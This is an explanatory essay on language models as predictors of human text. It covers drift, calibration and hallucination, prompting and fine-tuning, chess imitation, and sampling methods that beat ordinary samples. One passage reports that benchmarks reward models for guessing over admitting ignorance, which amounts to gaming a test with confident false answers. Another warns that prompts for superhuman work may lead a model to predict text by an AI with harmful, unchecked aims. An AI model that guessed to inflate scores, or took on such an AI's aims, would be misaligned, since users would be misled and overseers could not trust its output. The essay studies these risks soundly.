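An excess loss of 0.1 bits per token raises perplexity by only 7%. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 100 bits, so a typical human text is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as probable under the true distribution as under the model. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities could almost always tell human texts from the model's by comparing them, as long as the excess was spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few.

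Even models that predict better than people have a loss that exceeds the entropy by more than this. GPT-J's loss on the Pile is 0.5 bits per token lower than GPT-Neo-1.3B's. The entropy can't be higher than GPT-J's loss, so GPT-Neo-1.3B's loss must exceed the entropy by at least 0.5 bits per token, or 500 bits over 1,000 tokens.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the excess would have to be below about 0.03 bits for the entire text to guarantee that the ideal judge is right no more than 55% of the time. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token. A model with a larger excess might still hold the judge to 55%, but its log loss could not guarantee this.

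The model also has to continue from its own mistakes. During training, every prediction follows text from the training data, but when the model writes, its predictions follow its own output. One commenter in an online discussion gave the example of a chess commentary in which the model writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books rarely contain such errors, and the model then continues as if the statement were true, which leads it further from anything a person would write.

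Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this drift in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human web text and 61.2 on long texts it had generated, a difference of 1.4 bits per token. For an accurate model, the two figures should be about equal. In three other models of the time, the perplexity of generated text was 23% to 66% higher than that of human text. They also proved that, in the worst case, even a very small excess loss per token can let a long text drift far.

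The problem persists in larger models. Cao and colleagues tested base models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. They compared each model's log loss on human text with the entropy of its own text, up to 1,024 tokens long. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising.

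In the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap between the two was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. A model ten times larger therefore has a gap about 26% smaller for prose and 55% smaller for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference to the gap for prose. Larger models write better, but they drift at nearly the same rate as smaller ones.

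Cao and colleagues explain the difference between prose and code with a simple theory. In their imaginary model, writing goes wrong as soon as the model produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, and the model trains on m tokens, the chance of producing such a token at each step is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data reduces the chance tenfold. For prose, α is close to 1, and more data barely helps because new rare words keep appearing. With an exponent of −0.1, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data. The predicted exponents are fairly close to the measured ones, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the theory.

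Good writing is still possible despite drift. The calculation with a 1% error rate assumes that no error can be corrected, but people correct mistakes in their drafts. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that drifts may still predict a good next step at most points, so a program that checked the model's output and went back to fix errors could help. It could not help with their puzzle, because the model never learned the right first step.

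Post-training also reduces drift. Cao and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions had lower entropy than their base models but a higher log loss on human text. Lowering the temperature had the same effects. This helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent texts although their base models drift, and is direct evidence that writing can improve while prediction gets worse. In the largest models, the entropy was now too low, a sign of text with too little variety. The trade-off may not be inevitable, since Cao and colleagues proved that a method exists to reduce entropy without raising log loss, though they consider it impractical.

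### Calibration and false statements

Base models also state falsehoods, partly because they are well calibrated. Suppose a biography has reached the words "She was born on" and the model has no information about the date. The best prediction gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. If the model samples from those probabilities, it will state a date that is nearly always wrong. A careful writer would look up the date or leave it out.

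Kalai and colleagues made this into a theorem by comparing writing with judging. In their judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities do the judging: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

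where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements exceed the threshold and how often statements from the training distribution do. If there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the model is well calibrated, it must make errors in writing at least about twice as often as in judging.

Training to minimize log loss tends to keep δ small. If δ were not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor, and training would tend to find such a simple improvement.

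For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem relates a model's errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, reached a similar result without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". The newer theorem includes both and adds corrections for small samples. In the birthday example, with perfect calibration and 364 wrong dates for each person, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million training examples, but only 8% for one million.

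Kalai and colleagues prove that an imperfect model must either be badly calibrated or make errors about facts it could not have learned. This does not mean that all language models must hallucinate. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a terrible predictor. A perfect predictor would also make none if its training data contained none, but it would need an impractical amount of data. The theorem also does not give the share of false statements in ordinary prose, because most sentences do not state an arbitrary fact.

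Post-training could teach a model to admit when it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. The original training in prediction is therefore not the only cause of false statements by assistants.

### The dispute over human-level language modelling

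Matthew Barnett and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about what the Redwood experiments meant. Barnett thought it misleading to call the models superhuman at language modelling, because people build them to write. He proposed calling a model human-level when a judge can't reliably tell its long texts from real ones. If engineers trained a robot to imitate tennis players, he said, most people would call it human-level when it played as well as the players, not when it could predict their next muscle movement.

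Barnett treated a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts, and next-token prediction as just a convenient way to train one. He considered one model better than another if it had a lower cross-entropy against the true distribution of text. Shah accepted this measure but drew the opposite conclusion, that a model that beats people token by token also beats them on whole texts. Shah is right under Barnett's definition, because by the chain rule a text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

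Barnett replied that a person's article has a relatively high probability under the true distribution of human text, while a model's long article has an extremely low one because it loses coherence in ways that no person would. These premises are plausible for the models of 2022, but they don't support his conclusion that people had the better cross-entropy. They concern the probability of the model's texts under the true distribution, whereas cross-entropy depends on the probability of human texts under the model. The program that writes gibberish half the time is still within one bit of a perfect predictor on any human text.

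Barnett conceded that a person's cross-entropy would probably be very high, since people would not think to give any probability to some kinds of text. He added that a model also gives almost any actual long text a probability close to zero. Shah answered that the same is true of any long series of coin flips. A predictor should be judged by comparing the probability it gives a whole text with the probability another predictor gives the same text, even if both are tiny.

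The true probability of a text is not a good measure of writing either. By that measure, a program that printed the same common legal notice every time would score higher than any novelist. Barnett's test with a judge is better, but Shah objected that it makes humans unbeatable by definition. If the task is to produce what Shah would write, no model can do it better than Shah.

The objection is correct for a single author, but weaker for the internet as a whole. Shah acknowledged that everyone together produces internet text, while the model is compared with only one person. He doubted that he could pass for a typical range of internet authors, because a judge who learned over time would notice his quirks of style. A model could therefore be better than any individual at imitating that range, although not better than humanity as a whole. The objection also matters less for Barnett's purpose,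 since a model only has to equal people to count as human-level.

In practice, the result of Barnett's test also depends on the judge. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports a test on 300 English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, while people who rarely used them were poor judges. The same articles would have passed Barnett's test with some judges and failed it with others. The generated articles came from assistants, so the experienced judges may have recognized habits from post-training rather than the errors of an imperfect predictor.

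Automatic detectors would not settle the matter either. Most assume that a language model assigns a higher probability to generated text than to human text. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* because the difference in probability varies from token to token. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, the assumption held for text generated with beam search but not with ordinary sampling.

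Barnett is therefore right that the Redwood experiments did not show human-level writing, and Shah is right that they measured language modelling in the usual sense of the term.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that predicting everyone on the internet is harder than being any one of them. Someone can publish a list of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes, but a model has to factor each number to predict its factors. Yudkowsky was answering people who think a model trained on human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, and his example shows that the training task has no such ceiling. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that we can learn little about a model that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's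 move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by guessing. Christiano's reply is correct, and it also applies to writing. A model can keep lowering its loss by learning style, facts and common phrases long before it can do the hardest things that perfect prediction would require.

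## What a prompt can draw out of a model that predicts human text

Yudkowsky's example concerns what a model might have to learn in order to predict people. It doesn't follow that the model will show all of this when someone prompts it, because an accurate prediction of a person's text includes the person's limitations. The argument that these limitations put a ceiling on what a prompt can get has three premises:

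1. A perfect predictor's samples have the same distribution as human text.
2. Given a prompt, its samples have the same distribution as the human text that would follow that prompt.
3. The text that would follow a prompt is only as good as whatever would plausibly have produced it.

So no prompt can get better work from a perfect predictor than the prompt's plausible authors would have written. But most texts are much worse than the best ones, so a prompt that fits only an excellent author's work should still produce writing far better than the average web page.

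Better prediction makes the limit stricter. Suppose one pupil in five thinks 7 × 8 is 54, and the others answer 56. A model that has learned the multiplication table but nothing about pupils might give 56 a probability of 0.99 and 54 a probability of 0.01. Its average loss on pupils' answers is 1.34 bits. A perfect predictor gives 54 a probability of 0.2 and has an average loss of 0.72 bits, but a fifth of its sampled answers are wrong. As a model's predictions improve, it makes fewer errors that no person would make, such as the nonsense GPT-2 sometimes produces, but it reproduces human errors more exactly.

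### Predicting a weak chess player

A model's skill at prediction is different from the skill of the author it predicts. If a model recognizes a weak chess player, it should predict a weak move, even if it can find a better one. Finding the better move may even help it predict, because it can then estimate how hard that move is for a beginner to see.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program that predicts human chess moves. The paper reports that strong chess programs are poorly suited to predicting these moves. The usual ways of weakening them don't make them play like people of a particular strength. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later version that adapts its predictions to the skill of both players. This version predicted blunders better than the original Maia, although all the models were less accurate on bad moves than on good ones, because bad moves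 are more random.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest version. Given the recent positions and both players' ratings, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves in a large set of online games, compared with 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a much larger language model from OpenAI. Monroe and colleagues also used the same kind of network in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays to win. That network learned from the program's games against itself, and the program became strong enough to win tournaments against Stockfish, usually considered the best chess program. Nearly the same design learned to predict people in one case and a superhuman player in the other.

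A single network can also have more skill than it shows. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million online chess games, written as strings of moves. The models learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

Karvonen then trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. For the larger model, which has 50 million parameters, the classifiers identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. They also distinguished players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. (Ratings run from about 500 for weak players to about 3,000 for the best.) The model had apparently learned to estimate the players' skill because this helps predict their moves.

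To change that estimate, Karvonen took the difference between the model's average activity over 2,000 games by strong players and its average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added this "skill vector" to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model played against Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1,300. The table shows the larger model's win rate, with a draw counted as half a win.

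| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen's explanation for the poor results after random moves is that such openings look like weak play, so the model predicts more bad moves. The classifier's results support this, since it labelled 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The skill vector is stronger evidence, because it made the model win 2.6 times as often even though the opening moves were just as bad and the model had learned nothing new about chess. The win rate stayed below 69.6%, perhaps because random moves also lead to positions unlike those in the training games.

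In ordinary games, the skill vector added less than three percentage points to the model's win rate. Karvonen suggests that the players in the training data, whose average rating was 1,690, were already better than the model. A model weaker than the people it predicts is limited mainly by its own ability, but as it improves, its play depends more on whom it predicts.

### What a title implies about the text below it

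A prompt gives a language model evidence about its author, just as opening moves give evidence about a player. Suppose someone wants a full solution to a famous open problem and gives a perfect predictor a title that claims one. Of all the documents the model might be predicting, suppose one in a million is a genuine solution, one in a thousand is a paper that wrongly claims to have one, and one in a thousand is fiction or a joke. Assume that all of these documents, and no others, have such a title.

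The author of the prompt then adds some evidence, such as the name of a respected institute, that is 100 times as likely to appear with a genuine solution as with either alternative. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a genuine solution = (0.000001 / 0.002) × 100 = 1/20

| Explanation of the text | Before the title | Given the title | Given the title and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 4.8% |
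| False claim | 0.1% | 49.98% | 47.6% |
| Fiction or joke | 0.1% | 49.98% | 47.6% |

The evidence would have to favour the genuine solution by 2,000 to 1 to make it as likely as all the alternatives combined, and by 38,000 to 1 to raise its probability to 95%. Two independent pieces of evidence at 100 to 1 each would raise it to 83%, but evidence in a prompt rarely helps that much. Famous mathematicians seldom endorse a mistaken paper, but a story about the discovery could easily include such an endorsement. If the endorsement favours a genuine solution over a false claim by 100 to 1, but doesn't favour it over fiction at all, the probability of a genuine solution rises only from 0.05% to 0.1%.

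Even a 4.8% chance of a genuine solution would be valuable with a perfect predictor, because about one sample in 20 would be correct. But an actual model would also have to be able to solve the problem, since otherwise better evidence in the prompt would only make its text look more like a solution.

### Conditioning on observations

Hubinger and colleagues study how people could safely use a powerful predictor, especially for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and then to training data.

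On this view, a prompt can supply an observation but not a fact. It can contain a news report that someone has proved a theorem, but it can't make the proof correct. The model has to infer what probably led to the observation, which can include earlier events. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday.

The same observation can also lead a better-informed model to a different conclusion. Suppose a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore lead its successor to a different inference.

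Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and always took the most probable token. The model began by writing that there was no single solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which works on the problem. The model then described its text as presenting a full solution.

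The added words clearly changed the kind of document the model predicted, but there is little sign that they improved the quality of what it wrote. The text promised principles and strategies without stating any. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicted a report claiming to solve the problem, which may not be its best attempt at solving it. They also tried each prompt only once, on a model that OpenAI had post-trained. With the base model, adding "ARC Technical Report" did not seem to work.

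They expect better prompts could largely solve the problem of fiction. A prompt could show that the document stayed online for several days, was not published on April 1, and received detailed technical analyses and signed endorsements. Developers could also train the model on texts labelled with their dates and web addresses, then put such a label in the prompt. The label should be better evidence than an endorsement in the text, because a story's author can invent an endorsement but does not control the labels in the training data.

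When a text describes a very unlikely set of observations, it is more likely that someone wrote it as a prompt for a language model. The web contains many such prompts. A model might then predict how the prompt would continue, not what would follow if its claims were true.

### The present and the future

Researchers in 2050 will presumably know things that nobody knows today. If a model could predict what they will write, a prompt could draw out some of that knowledge. But the model might instead predict a present-day text that claims to come from 2050. Such a text is usually fiction, and its author knows no more than anyone else today.

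Hubinger and colleagues tentatively think that the models of the time mostly predicted this kind of text. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 to judge whether newspaper articles were authentic, and varied the dates. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it accepted with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of how it treats future dates.

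Developers might be able to train a model to predict the real future by presenting the training texts in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than what it has already seen. However, it would mostly practice predicting a short time ahead, and it might not be able to predict several decades of research. Date labels would at least make it clearer which year the prompt is about.

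Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a model predicts only the present, its predictions can't draw out a skill that nobody in the present could plausibly have, even if the model has that skill. This is like the chess case, except that here the model is better than everyone it predicts, so even the best choice of author leaves some of its ability unused.

Prompting a model to predict text from the future is not always wise, because the future may contain powerful AI systems with harmful aims, and the model might predict what those systems would write. Prompting it for an extraordinary achievement in the present carries a similar risk, because the model may assign a higher probability to a hidden AI having produced the text than to people having done so.

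### How high the ceiling might be

Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could draw out any ability up to what they call the "max human" level, meaning anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. That is well beyond what any one person could write.

They think this is the most one can safely ask for, though prediction can produce more. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, once AI systems write better than people in some field, a prompt for extremely good work makes an AI the most probable author. Predictions therefore stay at human level only as long as people are the best plausible authors. A prompt for work beyond that level may get a prediction of an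 AI whose aims nobody has checked.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend not asking for more than the model can do. One could order prompts from most to least plausible, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, without producing better work.

No experiment has shown that a prompt can get a model to produce work equal to five years' work by an expert team. A prompt that presents such work as finished describes an improbable document, so false claims and fiction are competing explanations for the text, as they were for the full solution. The model must also be able to do the work. Hubinger and colleagues expect that it would often have to write out its reasoning step by step, which gives it more computation and makes the text look more like the work of a good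 reasoner.

A model may also use some of its capacity to predict details of style that don't help with difficult tasks. Hubinger and colleagues think a prompt can reduce this problem by making the format and the author's voice clear. Those details then become easier to predict, and the model may have more capacity left for the content.

### Authors who do not exist

A prompt can imply an author who is plausible but doesn't exist. Suppose a paper requires a knowledge of medieval shipbuilding that one person in 10,000 has, and an equally rare knowledge of fluid dynamics. If the two are independent, about 80 of the world's eight billion people have both. If the paper also requires an equally rare knowledge of Old Norse, probably nobody could write it alone. But such a person could exist, and a model may have trained on a lot of text about all three subjects. A prompt could therefore call for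 a paper that no living person could write, even though writing it is within human ability.

It is less certain that the model would combine the subjects well. If nobody has written such a paper, the model has no example of how the knowledge fits together. The ceiling argument allows the result to be better than any existing work on the question, but doesn't guarantee it.

By the same argument, a predictor could write much faster than people can. A novelist may rewrite a page ten times, and readers see only the last version. A perfect predictor of published novels would produce the equivalent of that version immediately. An actual network can do only limited computation per token, so its first draft can't be expected to match months of revision.

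The argument barely applies to prompts that have no plausible author. A perfect predictor has the lowest possible log loss on the texts that people write. If nobody would ever write a certain prompt, that loss doesn't depend on what the model outputs after it. In practice, the output depends on how the network generalizes from its training texts.

Maia-3 provides a simple example. For each player's rating k, the network receives a mixture of two learned inputs:

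input for rating k = (1 − k/5000) × weak input + (k/5000) × strong input

A user could enter a rating of 4,000, although the best human players have ratings of about 3,000. The formula would still turn it into an input, and the network would still choose a move. That move could be better than a human champion's, or it could be terrible. No human has had that rating, so the network's accuracy on human games can't settle which is more likely.

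Real models can therefore exceed the ceiling. Their prediction errors usually make their text worse than the predicted author's, but an error could also make it better. For example, a model that has not learned pupils' mistakes would answer 56 every time. Changing the sampling temperature, selecting among many samples, and reinforcement learning are more deliberate ways to depart from plain prediction.

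### Prompting and fine-tuning for literary writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides a good test of prompting. Language models and 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers earned $75 for each excerpt and had no time limit.

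Each task was to write an excerpt of up to 450 words. The instructions included 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of the passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, assistants from 2024, received the same instructions as the writers.

For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. They split the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left out the passage the model would later have to recreate.

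The 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees did the same. The table shows how often each group chose the model's excerpt:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
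| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For style, the writers' odds ratio was 0.16 for the prompted models and 8.16 after fine-tuning. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the person's, so it is the square of the odds of choosing the model's. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the writers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the person's, not eight times. The table's percentages for prompted models come from the same conversion.

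*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a later paper about the experiment, reports that experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the model's excerpt in 62% after it was fine-tuned. These figures look more decisive partly because they count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair.

GPT-4o produced better literary writing after a little more training than it did with prompting alone. Although the prompt was unusually detailed, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts to the model's. Fine-tuning reversed their preference, at a median cost of $81 per author for training and generating the text.

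Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, since it used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt. But models trained on authors with many books did no better than those trained on authors with few, which suggests that much of the improvement came from abilities the model already had. Hubinger and colleagues regard fine-tuning as another possible way to condition a model. If that is right, the experiment shows that prompts can draw out much less than a model can do, so the results from prompting don't show that the model's ability is low.

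The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is not perfectly controlled. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. Each fine-tuned version of that model wrote only one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones. The writers' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts is fairly uncertain on quality, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%, but much clearer on style.

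The general readers already thought the prompted models wrote better than the people did. However, these readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, while the writers agreed much more. Whether a prompted model writes as well as a good human author therefore depends on which group is judging.

The prompted models' weakness may also come from post-training rather than the limits of prediction, since assistants apparently have habits that 20 excerpts of good prose do not remove. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers tended to like prompted excerpts less when Pangram rated them as more machine-generated, and clichés explained part of this effect.

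*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measures how post-training changes the writing of two families of open seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The base and post-trained versions wrote short stories from the same ten prompts. The paper measures how predictable the stories were by the loss per token of a model from the other family. That loss was 7.0% to 9.2% lower on the post-trained OLMo-2 stories than on the base model's, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr.

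More predictable stories are not necessarily worse, since some of a base model's surprising words are nonsense. But because post-training can change a model's writing this much, an experiment with assistants can't show how well a base model would imitate an author from the same 20 excerpts.

No one tested whether the fine-tuned models wrote better than the authors they imitated. Readers judged quality by comparing a model's imitation with a person's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they could not use the authors' own passages because readers might have already seen them or found them online. A perfect predictor of Margaret Atwood's prose would write as well as Atwood, so a model can beat a graduate student's imitation of her and still write far worse than a perfect predictor would.

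## Getting better output than the model's ordinary samples

The limit on what a prompt can elicit applies to faithful samples, meaning text drawn token by token from a good predictor's own probabilities. A program can also use those probabilities to compare two existing texts, favour choices on which many authors agree, favour whole texts to which the model assigns high probability, or write many drafts and keep the best. Reinforcement learning can build some of these methods into the model.

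### Comparing texts instead of writing them

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can tell how an experiment came out. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or exchanging the roles of two brain regions. The test, BrainBench, has 200 of these pairs, and the task is to pick the real abstract in each.

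A program computed each model's perplexity on both versions and chose the version with the lower perplexity, so the models did not have to write anything. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on the item was in the top 20% raised the human average to 66.2%.

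Asking the same models for a neuroscientist's forecast would probably produce less accurate predictions, because a perfect predictor of such forecasts would be right about as often as neuroscientists are. But the results in real abstracts come from experiments, so a model's probabilities for them can reflect patterns across thousands of studies, more than any one person has read.

Choosing the more probable result also beats sampling. Suppose a calibrated model always gives one of two results twice the probability of the other. The more probable result is the real one two thirds of the time, so choosing it every time scores 67%. Sampling according to the model's probabilities scores only 56% (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3).

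Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had already seen the abstracts. They used a standard test for memorized text, which did flag the Gettysburg Address. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online as drafts. A small model they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test items, still beat the experts.

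Any awkward wording in the edited sentences can't explain most of the models' success, because the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result. Clues in the rest of the abstract are harder to rule out, because its authors wrote the background after they knew the result. The human experts saw the same clues, so the contest was fair, but choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting an experiment that nobody has run, and someone has to supply the two candidates.

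*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model follows an argument as a scientist would. Luo and colleagues also call the models well calibrated, but they show only that the models were right more often when the two perplexities were further apart. This helps in deciding when to trust a model, but it doesn't show that any stated probability matches how often the model is right.

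Base models did better on BrainBench than versions of the same models trained for conversation. Post-training can evidently make a model's probabilities less accurate even when it makes the model easier to talk to.

### Cancelling errors that differ between authors

Low-temperature sampling can make a model better than the people it learned from, if they make different mistakes. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in two-thirds of positions, and exactly one of them is wrong in each position. A model that perfectly predicts the distribution of their moves gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so its ordinary samples are right as often as each player is. At a temperature of 0.5, the model plays the best move 80% of the time, and if it always plays the most probable move, it is right every time.

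Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote and has the same weaknesses. If all three players make the same mistake in the same positions, the model makes it too, at any temperature. If only one player knows the best move and the other two agree on a bad one, lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

However, the best move can be the most probable one even when most players don't choose it. Suppose there are five players and 20 possible moves in each position. In every position, one player knows the best move and the other four choose at random. The best move has a probability of 24%, and every other move has 4%. If each player knows the best move in the same number of positions, each is right only 24% of the time, but a model that always plays the most probable move is right every time.

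Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove general versions of these results. If every author is equally likely to face every situation, a perfect predictor's ordinary samples can't beat the best author on average, because those samples are a mixture of what the authors do. Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best author if and only if always taking the most probable choice does.

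"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested three language models of 50 million parameters, trained on chess games from Lichess. The models saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, neither was rated higher than the best players it had trained on.

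Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder that other weak players would often have avoided.

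The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In common positions, the players in this set did choose from a narrower range of moves than the players in the other two sets. But three sets of games are too few to establish the cause, and the comparison leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. A network of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1,500 without being given the board position, however good its training games are.

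Zhang and colleagues say their results show that the method removes errors, not that it discovers solutions an expert could not find. The method also needs a right answer that authors tend to agree on. They found that low temperatures helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A story has no correct next word, so a low temperature just favours whatever is most common, and a very low one leads to repetitive loops.

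### Favouring probable texts as a whole

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the probabilities of complete texts instead of single tokens. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each text with probability

P(text)^α / Z

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This looks like lowering the temperature to 1/α, but the two can favour opposite choices.

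Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a 40% probability and always leads to the same solution. Opening B has a 60% probability and leads to one of three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%.

| Method | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 84% | 16% |

Low temperature gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so it favours B. Power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, so it favours A, which leads to the most probable complete solution. This helps if more probable solutions are more likely to be correct, and if the model might otherwise choose an opening with no good continuation.

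A program can't calculate Z, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a draft, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version. If it rewrites by ordinary sampling, it keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [P(new) / P(old)]^(α − 1))

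With α = 4, the program always keeps a rewrite that is more probable than the old version, and keeps one that is half as probable one time in eight. With enough rewrites, the distribution of the drafts approaches power sampling's target distribution. Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites after adding each block. In their experiments, they rewrote at a temperature of 0.25, which changes the formula slightly. For an average answer of 679 tokens, the method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

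They compared the method with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems (MATH500), programming problems (HumanEval) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. These are some of the scores:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
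| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the improvement over ordinary sampling comes from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Power sampling adds four to six percentage points and brings the model's performance close to that of the version trained by reinforcement learning. Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on programming, arose mainly because reinforcement learning made the model worse. Karan and Du also used a version of Phi that had already been trained to follow instructions, so it was not strictly a base model.

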